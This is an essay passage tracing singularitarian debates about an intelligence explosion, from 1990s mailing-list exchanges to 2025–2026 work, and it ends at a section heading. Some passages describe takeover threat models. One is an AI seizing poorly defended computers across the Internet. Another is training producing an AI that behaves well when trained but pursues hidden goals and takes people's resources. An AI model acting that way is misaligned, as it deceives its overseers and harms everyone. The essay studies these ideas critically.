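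Worley allowed for this in his story, where nanotechnology keeps the manufacturing quick. He wrote that a hard takeoff, a very fast move from human-level to superhuman intelligence, wasn't yet feasible because nanotechnology wasn't advanced enough. The earliest predicted dates he reported for a hard takeoff were between 2005 and 2010. He also thought software mattered more than hardware, although his own example was about processors.

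In his 1998 version, which involved no factory, Yudkowsky expected the last stage to take place in software, as an AI rewrote itself. He thought this stage might last a fraction of a second.

### Hanson's and More's objections

Hanson disputed the assumption that improving intelligence stays equally hard. He imagined an engineer whose task is to repeatedly make itself 1% smarter. If the task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But sensible engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.

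He gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, which should help them learn faster, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because chips also became harder to design.

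The IQ example is weak evidence against an explosion, since hardly anyone was using their higher IQ to raise IQs further. The engineers are a better comparison, because better computers did help them design better computers. But people still did much of the thinking, at human speed. The examples show that k is above 1, which Worley's story leaves out, but not that it would be above 2 for an AI that did all the work itself.

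Hanson's second objection was economic. He argued that a faster or smarter worker lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which makes the economy larger once without necessarily making it grow faster from then on. He accepted that larger economies might grow faster, but if so, the process had been going on for millennia and gave no reason to expect more than the acceleration already visible in history.

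Max More found two assumptions in Vinge's scenario and doubted both:

- Once AI reaches human level, superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically.
- Once superintelligence exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

Against the first, More pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists, in humans, and that cognitive scientists haven't used theirs to become much smarter. An AI might think faster than any one scientist, but a large group of scientists can make up for that by dividing the work. He thought that speed would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point on the same occasion, writing that if we can now model the intelligence of a small insect, computers with a million times the speed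 and memory will give us "a lot of very fast insects".

More's comparison leaves out an important difference. A cognitive scientist who discovers a better way to think can't install it in their own brain, but an AI might be able to edit its own program and run many copies of the result. More accepted part of the feedback premise, since he thought superintelligences would find it easier than people do to build something even smarter, but he doubted that the process would be quick.

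He argued against the second assumption by pointing to constraints outside the computer. A superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and other people's cooperation, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected the effect of superintelligences to depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

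This second argument could be right even if an explosion happens. An AI might become vastly more intelligent in a week, but any construction it planned could still take three years to get planning permission.

### One winner or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Much of the disagreement was about whether one AI could gain a large lead. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might outgrow the rest of the world, while Hanson expected growth to spread across many competitors.

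Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that bursts of mutual improvement happen often but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

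Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that effective tools depend on thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users, and that no small team can supply them all.

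Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors need supplies from one another, share standards, or can copy one another's ideas. On his reading of history, the first successful form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out all the others, but the inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

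Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on the list mattered and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs should benefit more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools do.

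The doubling model shows why recursivity matters. Suppose two projects follow the series with k at 1, but one starts six months earlier. After three and a half years, the leader's AI runs at eight times its original speed and the follower's at four times. About five months later, the leader's AI is at 64 times and the follower's is still at four. If k were 2, the same head start would keep the leader's AI only about 19% faster, however long the projects ran. So people who disagree about how quickly the work gets harder will also tend to disagree about whether one project can win.

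But another assumption of the model is that neither project learns from the other. Hanson's argument about small insights and leaks applies to this assumption, because a follower who can copy the leader's latest design every month will never be more than about a month behind. Engelbart is only one case, and his team's tools never did the thinking, so his failure is weak evidence about an AI that does. Yudkowsky's example of human brains isn't much stronger evidence, since evolution produced them over a very long time and no rival species could copy the design.

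Anders Sandberg took Hanson's side on this in 1998. He noted that nuclear weapons had not let the United States stop other countries from developing their own, and thought it unlikely that anyone would build a superintelligence without competitors and earlier prototypes close behind. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between a small nation and the world economy in size.

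### Where people who took the name stand

Neither Hanson nor More is known for calling himself a singularitarian. In both the 1998 discussion and the 2008 debate, a singularitarian defended the intelligence explosion against critics who did not use that label. Singularitarians did not all agree among themselves, though these exchanges could suggest that they did. Kurzweil also called himself a singularitarian, and his forecast has a different shape from the explosion defended in those exchanges.

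Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity at 2045. The explosion Yudkowsky described in 1998 would take less than those sixteen years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted the logic of the feedback loop but argued, much as More had, that billions of human-level minds already exist and that adding some artificial ones wouldn't set off the loop at once. He based his dates on smooth long-run trends across whole industries, so his forecast doesn't depend on any one project pulling ahead.

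| Person | Uses the name | Ability | Feedback | Gains outrun difficulty | No serious bottleneck | One project far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Worley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once nanotechnology is ready | Not discussed in the FAQ |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, by 2029 | Yes | Yes, along smooth curves | Not at first | Not needed |
| Wood | Yes | Possibly within decades | Not part of his stance | Not part of his stance | Not part of his stance | Not part of his stance |
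| Hanson | Not known to | Yes | Weak | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| More | Not known to | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | Unlikely |

The singularitarians in the table who discuss feedback all expect it, but so does More, and even Hanson allows some. The singularitarians and the two critics differ more clearly on the difficulty premise. Yudkowsky, Worley and Kurzweil all think the gains will outpace the difficulty, and the critics doubt it. This is weak evidence of a shared belief, because Yudkowsky and Worley belonged to the same small circle and Worley's FAQ referred readers to Yudkowsky's writings for the details. Kurzweil's view is more independent, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how suddenly the change would come.

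Self-identified singularitarians may have agreed fairly widely that AI would help build better AI at an increasing rate, but two of the best known disagreed about whether this would take an afternoon or a couple of decades.

### The dispute after 2010

Later writers have continued the argument with better data, usually without calling anyone a singularitarian. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote the most detailed attack, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and focuses on how fast its intelligence would have to grow afterwards.

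Intelligence would have to grow very fast. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Thorstad quotes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The doubling model gives nearly the same figures if k is about 1.17. Thorstad thinks claims like these start out so implausible that they need very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't strong enough. World population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. In 1960 one model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

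Thorstad's next reason, a more general version of Hanson's, is that ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

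This is good evidence that k is above 1, but the semiconductor example doesn't show that it is above 2. To keep the same pace while productivity fell eighteenfold, the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which corresponds to a k of about 1.15. There was no explosion because the chips weren't doing the research. If they had been, each doubling of their capacity would have supplied much more new effort than the next doubling required.

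This calculation doesn't address Thorstad's other arguments, one of which is that k need not stay the same. Suppose k is 1.5 for the first three steps after the initial doubling, and 2.5 after that. The first four doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 years, but the next four take 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1 years. Someone who measured only the early steps would wrongly forecast an explosion. Thorstad raises this problem against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing like it. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's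 contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

Bottlenecks are another of his reasons. If an AI could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but the last tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, since exponential growth in computing has led at best to linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. Chess ratings are a poor measure for this purpose because the scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

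The case for the other side has also become more precise. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops that Worley treats as one. In the first, AI improves AI software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots produce more chips and build the factories and mines this requires.

The loops have different delays. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. Bringing a new chip technology into factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Davidson and his co-authors at the research group Forethought therefore expect the software loop to start first and run fastest. They define three explosions by how many loops each one needs:

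| Type of explosion | Loops it needs | Chance that progress would accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | About 90% |

These chances apply only if AI has already taken over the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They therefore mostly concern the difficulty premise, and the chance that progress actually accelerates must be lower.

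Davidson and colleagues ask whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, which is equivalent to asking whether k is below 2. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the doubling model, the central estimate gives a k of about 1.8, so the whole series lasts about nine times as long as its first doubling. The top of the range gives a k of about 1.2 and a series about two and a half times as long as its first doubling. The bottom gives a k of 5.7, so progress slows from the start. Someone who trusts these figures could reasonably side with either Yudkowsky or Hanson.

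For chips, Forethought's figure is about five doublings of output per doubling of effort, which matches the figure implied by Thorstad's eighteenfold drop. The two works agree about the industry's history but draw opposite lessons from it. Thorstad stresses that progress kept requiring more effort, while Forethought stresses that the improvement in chips more than made up for the extra effort. Forethought admits that the figure would be lower for thinking alone, since the industry's past effort also included equipment and experiments.

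Whether one project could get far ahead of the others also depends on the type of explosion. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" predicts that a software explosion would strongly concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely, because it would need mines, factories and robots that no single company owns. Yudkowsky's picture of one AI outgrowing the world fits the software explosion, while Hanson's expectation of growth across many competitors is closer to the full-stack one.

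Some forecasters expect bottlenecks to matter less than Forethought does. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Daniel Kokotajlo and others predict in *AI 2027* that AI research will speed up from twice to a hundred times its normal pace within a few years. That figure includes the time needed for experiments, so the forecast assumes that experiments won't hold research back for long.

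### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to begin checking the premises against events. These checks mostly concern the early premises, and the results have been mixed.

On the ability premise, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. It reports that some observers take this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way. But an AI can be integral to research without being as good at it as the people it works with.

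In October, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, but that it was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

These findings fit Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI had done nine-tenths of the work instantly, research would have been ten times faster. Since DeepMind found no significant acceleration, either people were still doing a large share of the work that mattered, or something else, such as training runs, was limiting the speed of research. But the findings don't test the difficulty premise, which concerns what happens after AI takes over the design work, because AI hadn't taken over that work at DeepMind.

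A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the same laboratory, sounded much more impressed. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in DeepMind's recent gains and credited it with the faster release of new models. If he was right, the feedback premise was already true to some degree.

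His remarks conflict with the October report less than they seem to. He used "recursive self-improvement" to mean techniques that let AI systems contribute to better versions of themselves, and an AI can contribute a great deal without removing the slowest step. He may also have been describing newer work than the report covered. But he gave no measurement of the effect, and the head of a company has reasons to describe its technology favourably. The October findings are therefore better evidence of how much AI had sped up research.

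There isn't yet an agreed way to measure the automation of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that most existing data comes from tests of what models can do, which may not reflect how much real research they have automated. They propose tracking the extent of automation and its effects directly, including whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it does everything else.

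There is less evidence for the lead premise. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with strengthening DeepMind's position among the leading laboratories, which suggests that no rival had by then used the same process to gain a lead too large to close.

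## Whether singularitarians agree that superintelligence should be built

In 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to set off an intelligence explosion within ten years, but by 2025 he was asking governments to stop anyone from doing so. He took the prospect seriously both times, so expecting an explosion doesn't determine what a person will want done about it.

Whether people should build superintelligence is really four questions:

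1. Would a superintelligence treat people well by default, without any special effort from its builders?
2. Can people change the outcome, or will much the same thing happen whatever they do?
3. Should people try to make it happen sooner?
4. May anyone use law or force to stop others from developing a technology that seems dangerous?

The first two are factual questions, though nobody can check the answers yet. The last two also depend on values, such as how much weight to give a death today relative to a risk to people not yet born.

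### Yudkowsky's case for speed

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, for an AI that could raise itself to superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that AI would arrive in about 2020 if nobody intervened, and that there was an even chance of nanotechnology by 2010 or sooner. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, because the new weapons would lack the limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely. He therefore thought AI had to be developed about ten years sooner, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

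The deadline also ruled out other routes. Some transhumanists would have preferred a singularity that began with human minds moved into computers, but Yudkowsky expected that around 2040 and thought it much harder to speed up than AI. He wrote that people couldn't "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky added two more reasons. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to live to see the singularity. He also thought waiting would gain nothing, because sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

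The daily deaths are a weaker argument for speed than they appear. About 55 million people died each year, a little under 1% of the six billion then alive. Even if a superintelligence would end death, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one percentage point. Anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to wait longer for the same reduction.

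The argument therefore depends on whether waiting makes the result safer, which is a factual question. Yudkowsky thought waiting made things more dangerous because of the threat of a nanotechnology war. He admitted he found it hard to picture how such a war would start, and none had occurred by the end of 2010.

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what to do because their values differ, as an example in Yudkowsky's plan shows. One course of action has a 30% chance of leading to a nanotechnology war and a 50% chance of leading to a singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20% and 45%. Yudkowsky proposed multiplying each probability by the value of its outcome and choosing the action with the higher total. If all other outcomes count as zero, the first action is better only if the singularity is more than twice as good as the war is bad. He said he had never done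 such calculations because rough magnitudes were usually enough.

He suggested that people might share the goal of a singularity even if it were certain to kill them all. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity" and considered it much less attractive than one that people survive. He wasn't predicting it, but he took seriously the idea that there is an objectively right answer about what should exist, and that a superintelligence might know it. He wrote that if it concluded that humans should cease to exist, perhaps it would be right, and people who understood the matter as well as it did would agree.

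Someone who thinks human survival matters in itself will reject this, whatever they believe about machines. But most of Yudkowsky's case didn't depend on it. A person with ordinary values who accepted his forecasts about nanotechnology and thought superintelligence would probably turn out well had good reason to want it built soon.

### Whether anyone may stop a dangerous technology

If nanotechnology was so dangerous, why not ban it? Yudkowsky gave four reasons for leaving it alone:

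- A ban in the industrial democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists.
- Each transhumanist feared some other transhumanist's favourite technology, so if they all tried to suppress what they feared, they would mostly sabotage one another.
- Fear of technology spreads, and a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws against AI.
- Nobody understood the future well enough to know which technologies it could do without. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the hardware that AI would run on.

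He accepted efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as governments do with nuclear weapons, but he objected to stopping their development. In his plan, he also told singularitarians to be ready to oppose or evade rules on AI research, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

In the autumn of 2000, Eugene Leitl, another transhumanist, said on the Extropian list that he would destroy an AI facility with a nuclear weapon if it posed a convincing threat, and that this should be standard procedure. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked why Leitl thought he knew better than the people running the facility. Yudkowsky said that one group would create one mind, and that mind would create the singularity. He argued that voting and laws made sense for decisions people face repeatedly, but that for a single engineering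 decision people should trust the engineer. He was willing to trust any successful AI team that showed a basic concern with making its AI friendly.

Later that day Yudkowsky added that he wasn't "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever built the first AI, but thought that coercion would only make things worse. He hoped that everyone on the list was a "free-enterpriser".

Leitl argued that if he was wrong, some researchers would be dead, but if the researchers were wrong, everyone would be. Yudkowsky replied that stopping AI by mistake could also kill everyone, because it would leave Earth defenceless against grey goo, a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything. He added that Leitl's mistake would involve deliberate murder. By the same rule, he argued, anyone who distrusted mind uploading could justify killing the people working on it, and Yudkowsky could justify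 killing Leitl for slowing AI down.

Leitl answered that runaway AI was worse than grey goo and that he wouldn't rule out a solution just because it was unpopular. He said he would treat credible developers of grey goo the same way. The next day he suggested that perhaps there should be a "Turing Police", though he thought the threat was two or three decades away. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, had told him that no such police existed or seemed to be developing.

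Much of this quarrel was about facts. Leitl thought the builders of a self-improving AI were likely to lose control of it, while Yudkowsky thought a careful team would probably succeed. But Yudkowsky also objected morally to killing people over a prediction, and Leitl said he could live with such errors if he had thought hard enough and taken second opinions.

Hal Finney separated the two kinds of disagreement more clearly than either of them. He pointed out that Leitl's fear would come true only if the method produced an AI, the AI's self-improvement didn't stall, it wanted to wipe people out, and it succeeded. Leitl also had to assume that wiping people out would be bad. Finney thought that a curious and more conscious successor to humanity "may not be entirely evil" from a distant enough point of view, though he didn't say that it should happen.

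Leitl, a transhumanist, took runaway AI as seriously as singularitarians did and concluded that someone should stop it. He isn't known for calling himself a singularitarian, though, so his position doesn't show that singularitarians disagreed about force.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky disliked bans before he formed his views on AI. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He had already used versions of this example in the plan and the Principles.

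In the late 1990s he also assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be moral. On that assumption, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence or how, and building it sooner is better.

The assumption fails if intelligence and goals can vary separately. If a superintelligence works to make people happy, reversing its goal and changing nothing else would produce one that is just as capable but works to make them miserable. This shows that a harmful superintelligence is possible, but not that one is likely, which Yudkowsky came to believe only gradually.

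The first stage was Friendly AI, in 2000 and 2001. By April 2001 his answer to the first question had changed, and he called it "unknown" whether a superintelligence's ethics would resemble kindness. He treated Friendly AI as a precaution in case his earlier view was wrong. His answer to the third question was still to go fast, and the Singularity Institute meant to start programming as soon as it had the money.

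A more thorough change followed. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw how badly it could have gone. He wrote the post from memory six years later, so the exact date is less certain than those of his emails. By 2010 the Institute's researchers had stopped trying to build a working AI and were looking for a design that someone could prove safe in advance.

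Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence in late 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a good one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and finally vanish because nobody needed it.

Over the following decade or so, he gave up hope of building one in time. In a half-joking post on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem and should at least try to fail with dignity. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2024 the Institute, by then called MIRI, put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, aiming for an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

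In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They reason that developers train an AI rather than writing its goals, and that rewarding good behaviour in training can produce an AI that behaves well during training but has other goals. In their view, almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with the matter and energy that people need to live, and people couldn't stop a superintelligence from taking them. They want governments to agree on a ban.

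| Date | Good by default? | What Yudkowsky wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Yes | Any superintelligence, as soon as possible |
| 2000–2001 | Probably ethical, but perhaps not kind | A Friendly AI, as soon as possible |
| After 2002 | No | A Friendly AI, once someone knows how to build it |
| Since 2022 | No, and nobody is close to a solution | A worldwide halt |

Yudkowsky reversed his position mainly because he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do and how hard it would be to make it behave differently. He had always wanted people to survive and to stop dying of old age, and MIRI wrote in 2024 that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems.

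Yudkowsky's view of coercion changed as well. In the *Time* article he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Leitl had proposed something close to this in 2000, and Yudkowsky had told him that just saying so made life less pleasant for everyone. Yudkowsky wanted states to enforce an international agreement, whereas Leitl wanted pre-emptive strikes to be standard procedure and didn't tie them to any agreement. But in 2000 Yudkowsky had also argued against regulation because he thought the engineers were the people to trust, and he no longer trusted them in this way.

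### More, Kurzweil and the passive singularitarians

Max More and Ray Kurzweil argued over the second question, whether people can influence the outcome, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange published on Kurzweil's website that February. More still expected the rapid but continuous "surge" he had predicted in 1998, in which people could be at different stages of becoming posthuman at the same time.

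Kurzweil also favoured the surge, and supported it with a simple mathematical model. The model assumes that knowledge about building computers grows at a rate proportional to the computers' power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential, which becomes very fast but never infinite. If power is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because people also spend more on computing as they learn more, knowledge in the equations becomes infinite at a definite time. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had worked through several such assumptions by email. Kurzweil concluded that the choice between a surge and a "wall", beyond which nobody can see, depends on a rather subtle difference in assumptions.

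More's chief worry was that believers might treat the singularity as a kind of salvation, due on a certain date and brought about by someone else. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". His example of the attitude was advocates of very long life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died.

Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity, since technology could still go badly wrong. But he also wrote that halting progress was "essentially impossible". He argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the trends, and he compared laws against particular kinds of research to stones in a river, which the water flows around. More thought the singularity was highly likely but not inevitable, since it would take hard work and some luck, and biological warfare might prevent it. He added that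 even a temporary, local setback could kill people, such as a patient who needed a treatment that religious conservatives had delayed. Kurzweil strongly agreed with this last point.

Kurzweil and More therefore disagreed about how firmly the trends would hold, but they wanted nearly the same things. In closing one message, More hoped that Kurzweil's earlier dates were right, because the sooner people mastered these technologies, the sooner they would conquer ageing and death. Kurzweil endorsed that sentence.

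In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) also made a value judgment, calling the idea that human beings are fine as they are "a misplaced fond remembrance". In his opinion, humans are a species that changes itself through technology, so trying to stop would go against their nature. A critic could accept all the trends he describes and still dislike where they lead.

### A man with an idea

Anders Sandberg wrote to the Extropian list that Kurzweil's account was "somewhat passive", because in it things happen and people react to them. Yudkowsky later made a harsher version of this complaint, four months after the exchange with More.

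Yudkowsky (2002) wrote *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* in reply to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also wrote on SL4. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil, saying that Kurzweil was working to help people understand the singularity. Goertzel was sure that Kurzweil did this partly to nudge the singularity in a better direction, one less affected by fear and incomprehension.

Yudkowsky replied that Kurzweil wanted to predict the singularity and had no interest in influencing it. He wrote that Kurzweil had met the idea with "blank incomprehension" whenever he raised it. Yudkowsky thought this was because admitting that people could make the singularity come sooner or turn out better would also mean admitting that it might not come, or might turn out badly, if they did nothing. That would weaken Kurzweil's claim that it was inevitable. In Yudkowsky's view, Kurzweil therefore defended the route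 that was easiest to defend on television, copying the brain region by region, and never mentioned that a general theory of intelligence might be quicker.

They also seemed to mean different events by "the singularity." Yudkowsky had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the singularity was ordinary technological progress.

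He still thought Kurzweil's work probably did more good than harm, since readers might search for "singularity" and find the Institute, but he considered this benefit accidental. He saw Kurzweil as "a man with an idea" and wished he knew how to turn such people into people with a cause, like the members of SL4.

The complaint is partly unfair, because Kurzweil did think people should try to influence the outcome. In February he had written that people needed to keep their "eye on the ethical ball", and that the period after the singularity should carry on the better human values, or at least that people should strive for this. But he proposed no specific action, and Yudkowsky's narrower point was that Kurzweil neither put his own money into speeding up the singularity nor urged students to work on it.

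Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both called themselves singularitarians, and both wanted a singularity soon. They disagreed about whether individuals could do much to influence it.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Eight years later, Goertzel had his own dispute with the Institute. It had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), in 2008, and he had held the title of Director of Research there for a time. In October 2010, after the Institute's sympathisers filled the comments on his blog with warnings about his work, he wrote a long reply.

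Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He said that he had never found a clear argument for this, so he pieced one together from things that people around the Institute often said:

| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
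|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Plausible, but perhaps great intelligence tends to bring empathy |
| Human values are fragile, so a roughly human set of values would soon drift into something hostile | Doubtful, because human values have changed a great deal and are fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level | Possible, but only after a gradual approach that people could watch |
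| A hard takeoff from a design without a proof of safety would probably be fatal | Unknown, and best studied by experiments on early systems |

He agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. But he wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rely on current physics, which may change, and on an exact definition of "safe", which nobody has.

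Goertzel proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to build a superhuman machine, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He thought it was too early to know which option was best, and he didn't rule out stopping.

Goertzel thought that stopping now would be an extremely bad idea, because people were dying and other dangerous technologies were under development. He suspected that humanity couldn't manage those technologies without help from AGI. When one commenter told him that going ahead without complete certainty of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust, he answered that anyone who held back a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma". He also thought that stopping wasn't a real option, because people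 wouldn't voluntarily halt technological progress.

Readers who sided with the Institute had a good answer to his point about fragile values. One wrote that the main danger is that giving a machine roughly human values is very hard and most AGI programmers underestimate how hard, not that a machine with such values would drift away from them. Human values may well have survived thousands of years of change, but humans passed them on to other humans, who had similar brains.

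Another reader questioned whether Nick Bostrom belonged on Goertzel's list of well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. Both Bostrom and Goertzel had urged caution, so the issue was whether Bostrom thought a project like OpenCog would probably be fatal if it succeeded.

Goertzel's opinion had changed little in ten years. In a message of October 2000 that Atkins forwarded to the Extropians, Goertzel wrote that he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil by itself and worried more about evil people using it. He reasoned that AIs wouldn't grow up among predators and prey, so they would have no inbuilt urge for aggression. This doesn't answer the Institute's worry that a machine could destroy people without any aggression, because it had another use for their atoms.

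The two sides wanted much the same things. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with a list of points on which Goertzel and Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, seemed to agree, including that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it. Goertzel also wanted people to steer the process, and his 2004 essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* has a chapter on "Singularity Stewardship".

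The remaining dispute was mostly about the four premises, but also about the burden of proof. The Institute's supporters thought that the builder of an AGI should first show that it is safe, while Goertzel thought that someone who wants the builder to stop should first show that it is probably dangerous. More evidence would narrow this second disagreement but might not end it, because the question is partly how much risk one person may impose on everyone else.

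### The accelerationists

Another group, the effective accelerationists (e/acc), has argued since 2022 that people should develop AI as fast as possible, that regulation mainly helps governments and large companies concentrate power, and that predictions of extinction are mistaken. The movement began among mostly pseudonymous writers on Twitter. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. Goertzel made the same point in his remark about his grandmother, as did Yudkowsky in his remark about his grandparents.

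Accelerationists answer the third and fourth questions much as Yudkowsky did in 2000, but for different reasons. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before dangerous nanotechnology, and would have had less reason to hurry if he had thought nanotechnology was a century away. Accelerationists expect growth and competition to produce good results in general, so their view doesn't depend on when a particular danger will arrive.

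Accelerationists disagree with the Yudkowsky of 2025 mainly about facts: whether superintelligence would be fatal by default, and whether a worldwide ban could work without creating something like a tyranny. Some also disagree with him about values. The movement's founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. An accelerationist who believes this might not mind a future without humans, so evidence about what an AI would do to people wouldn't necessarily change their mind. Andreessen, by contrast, appeals to human lives.

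Accelerationists want superintelligence as soon as possible, but they don't usually call themselves singularitarians.

### Looking for a common policy

The people who did take the name gave these answers:

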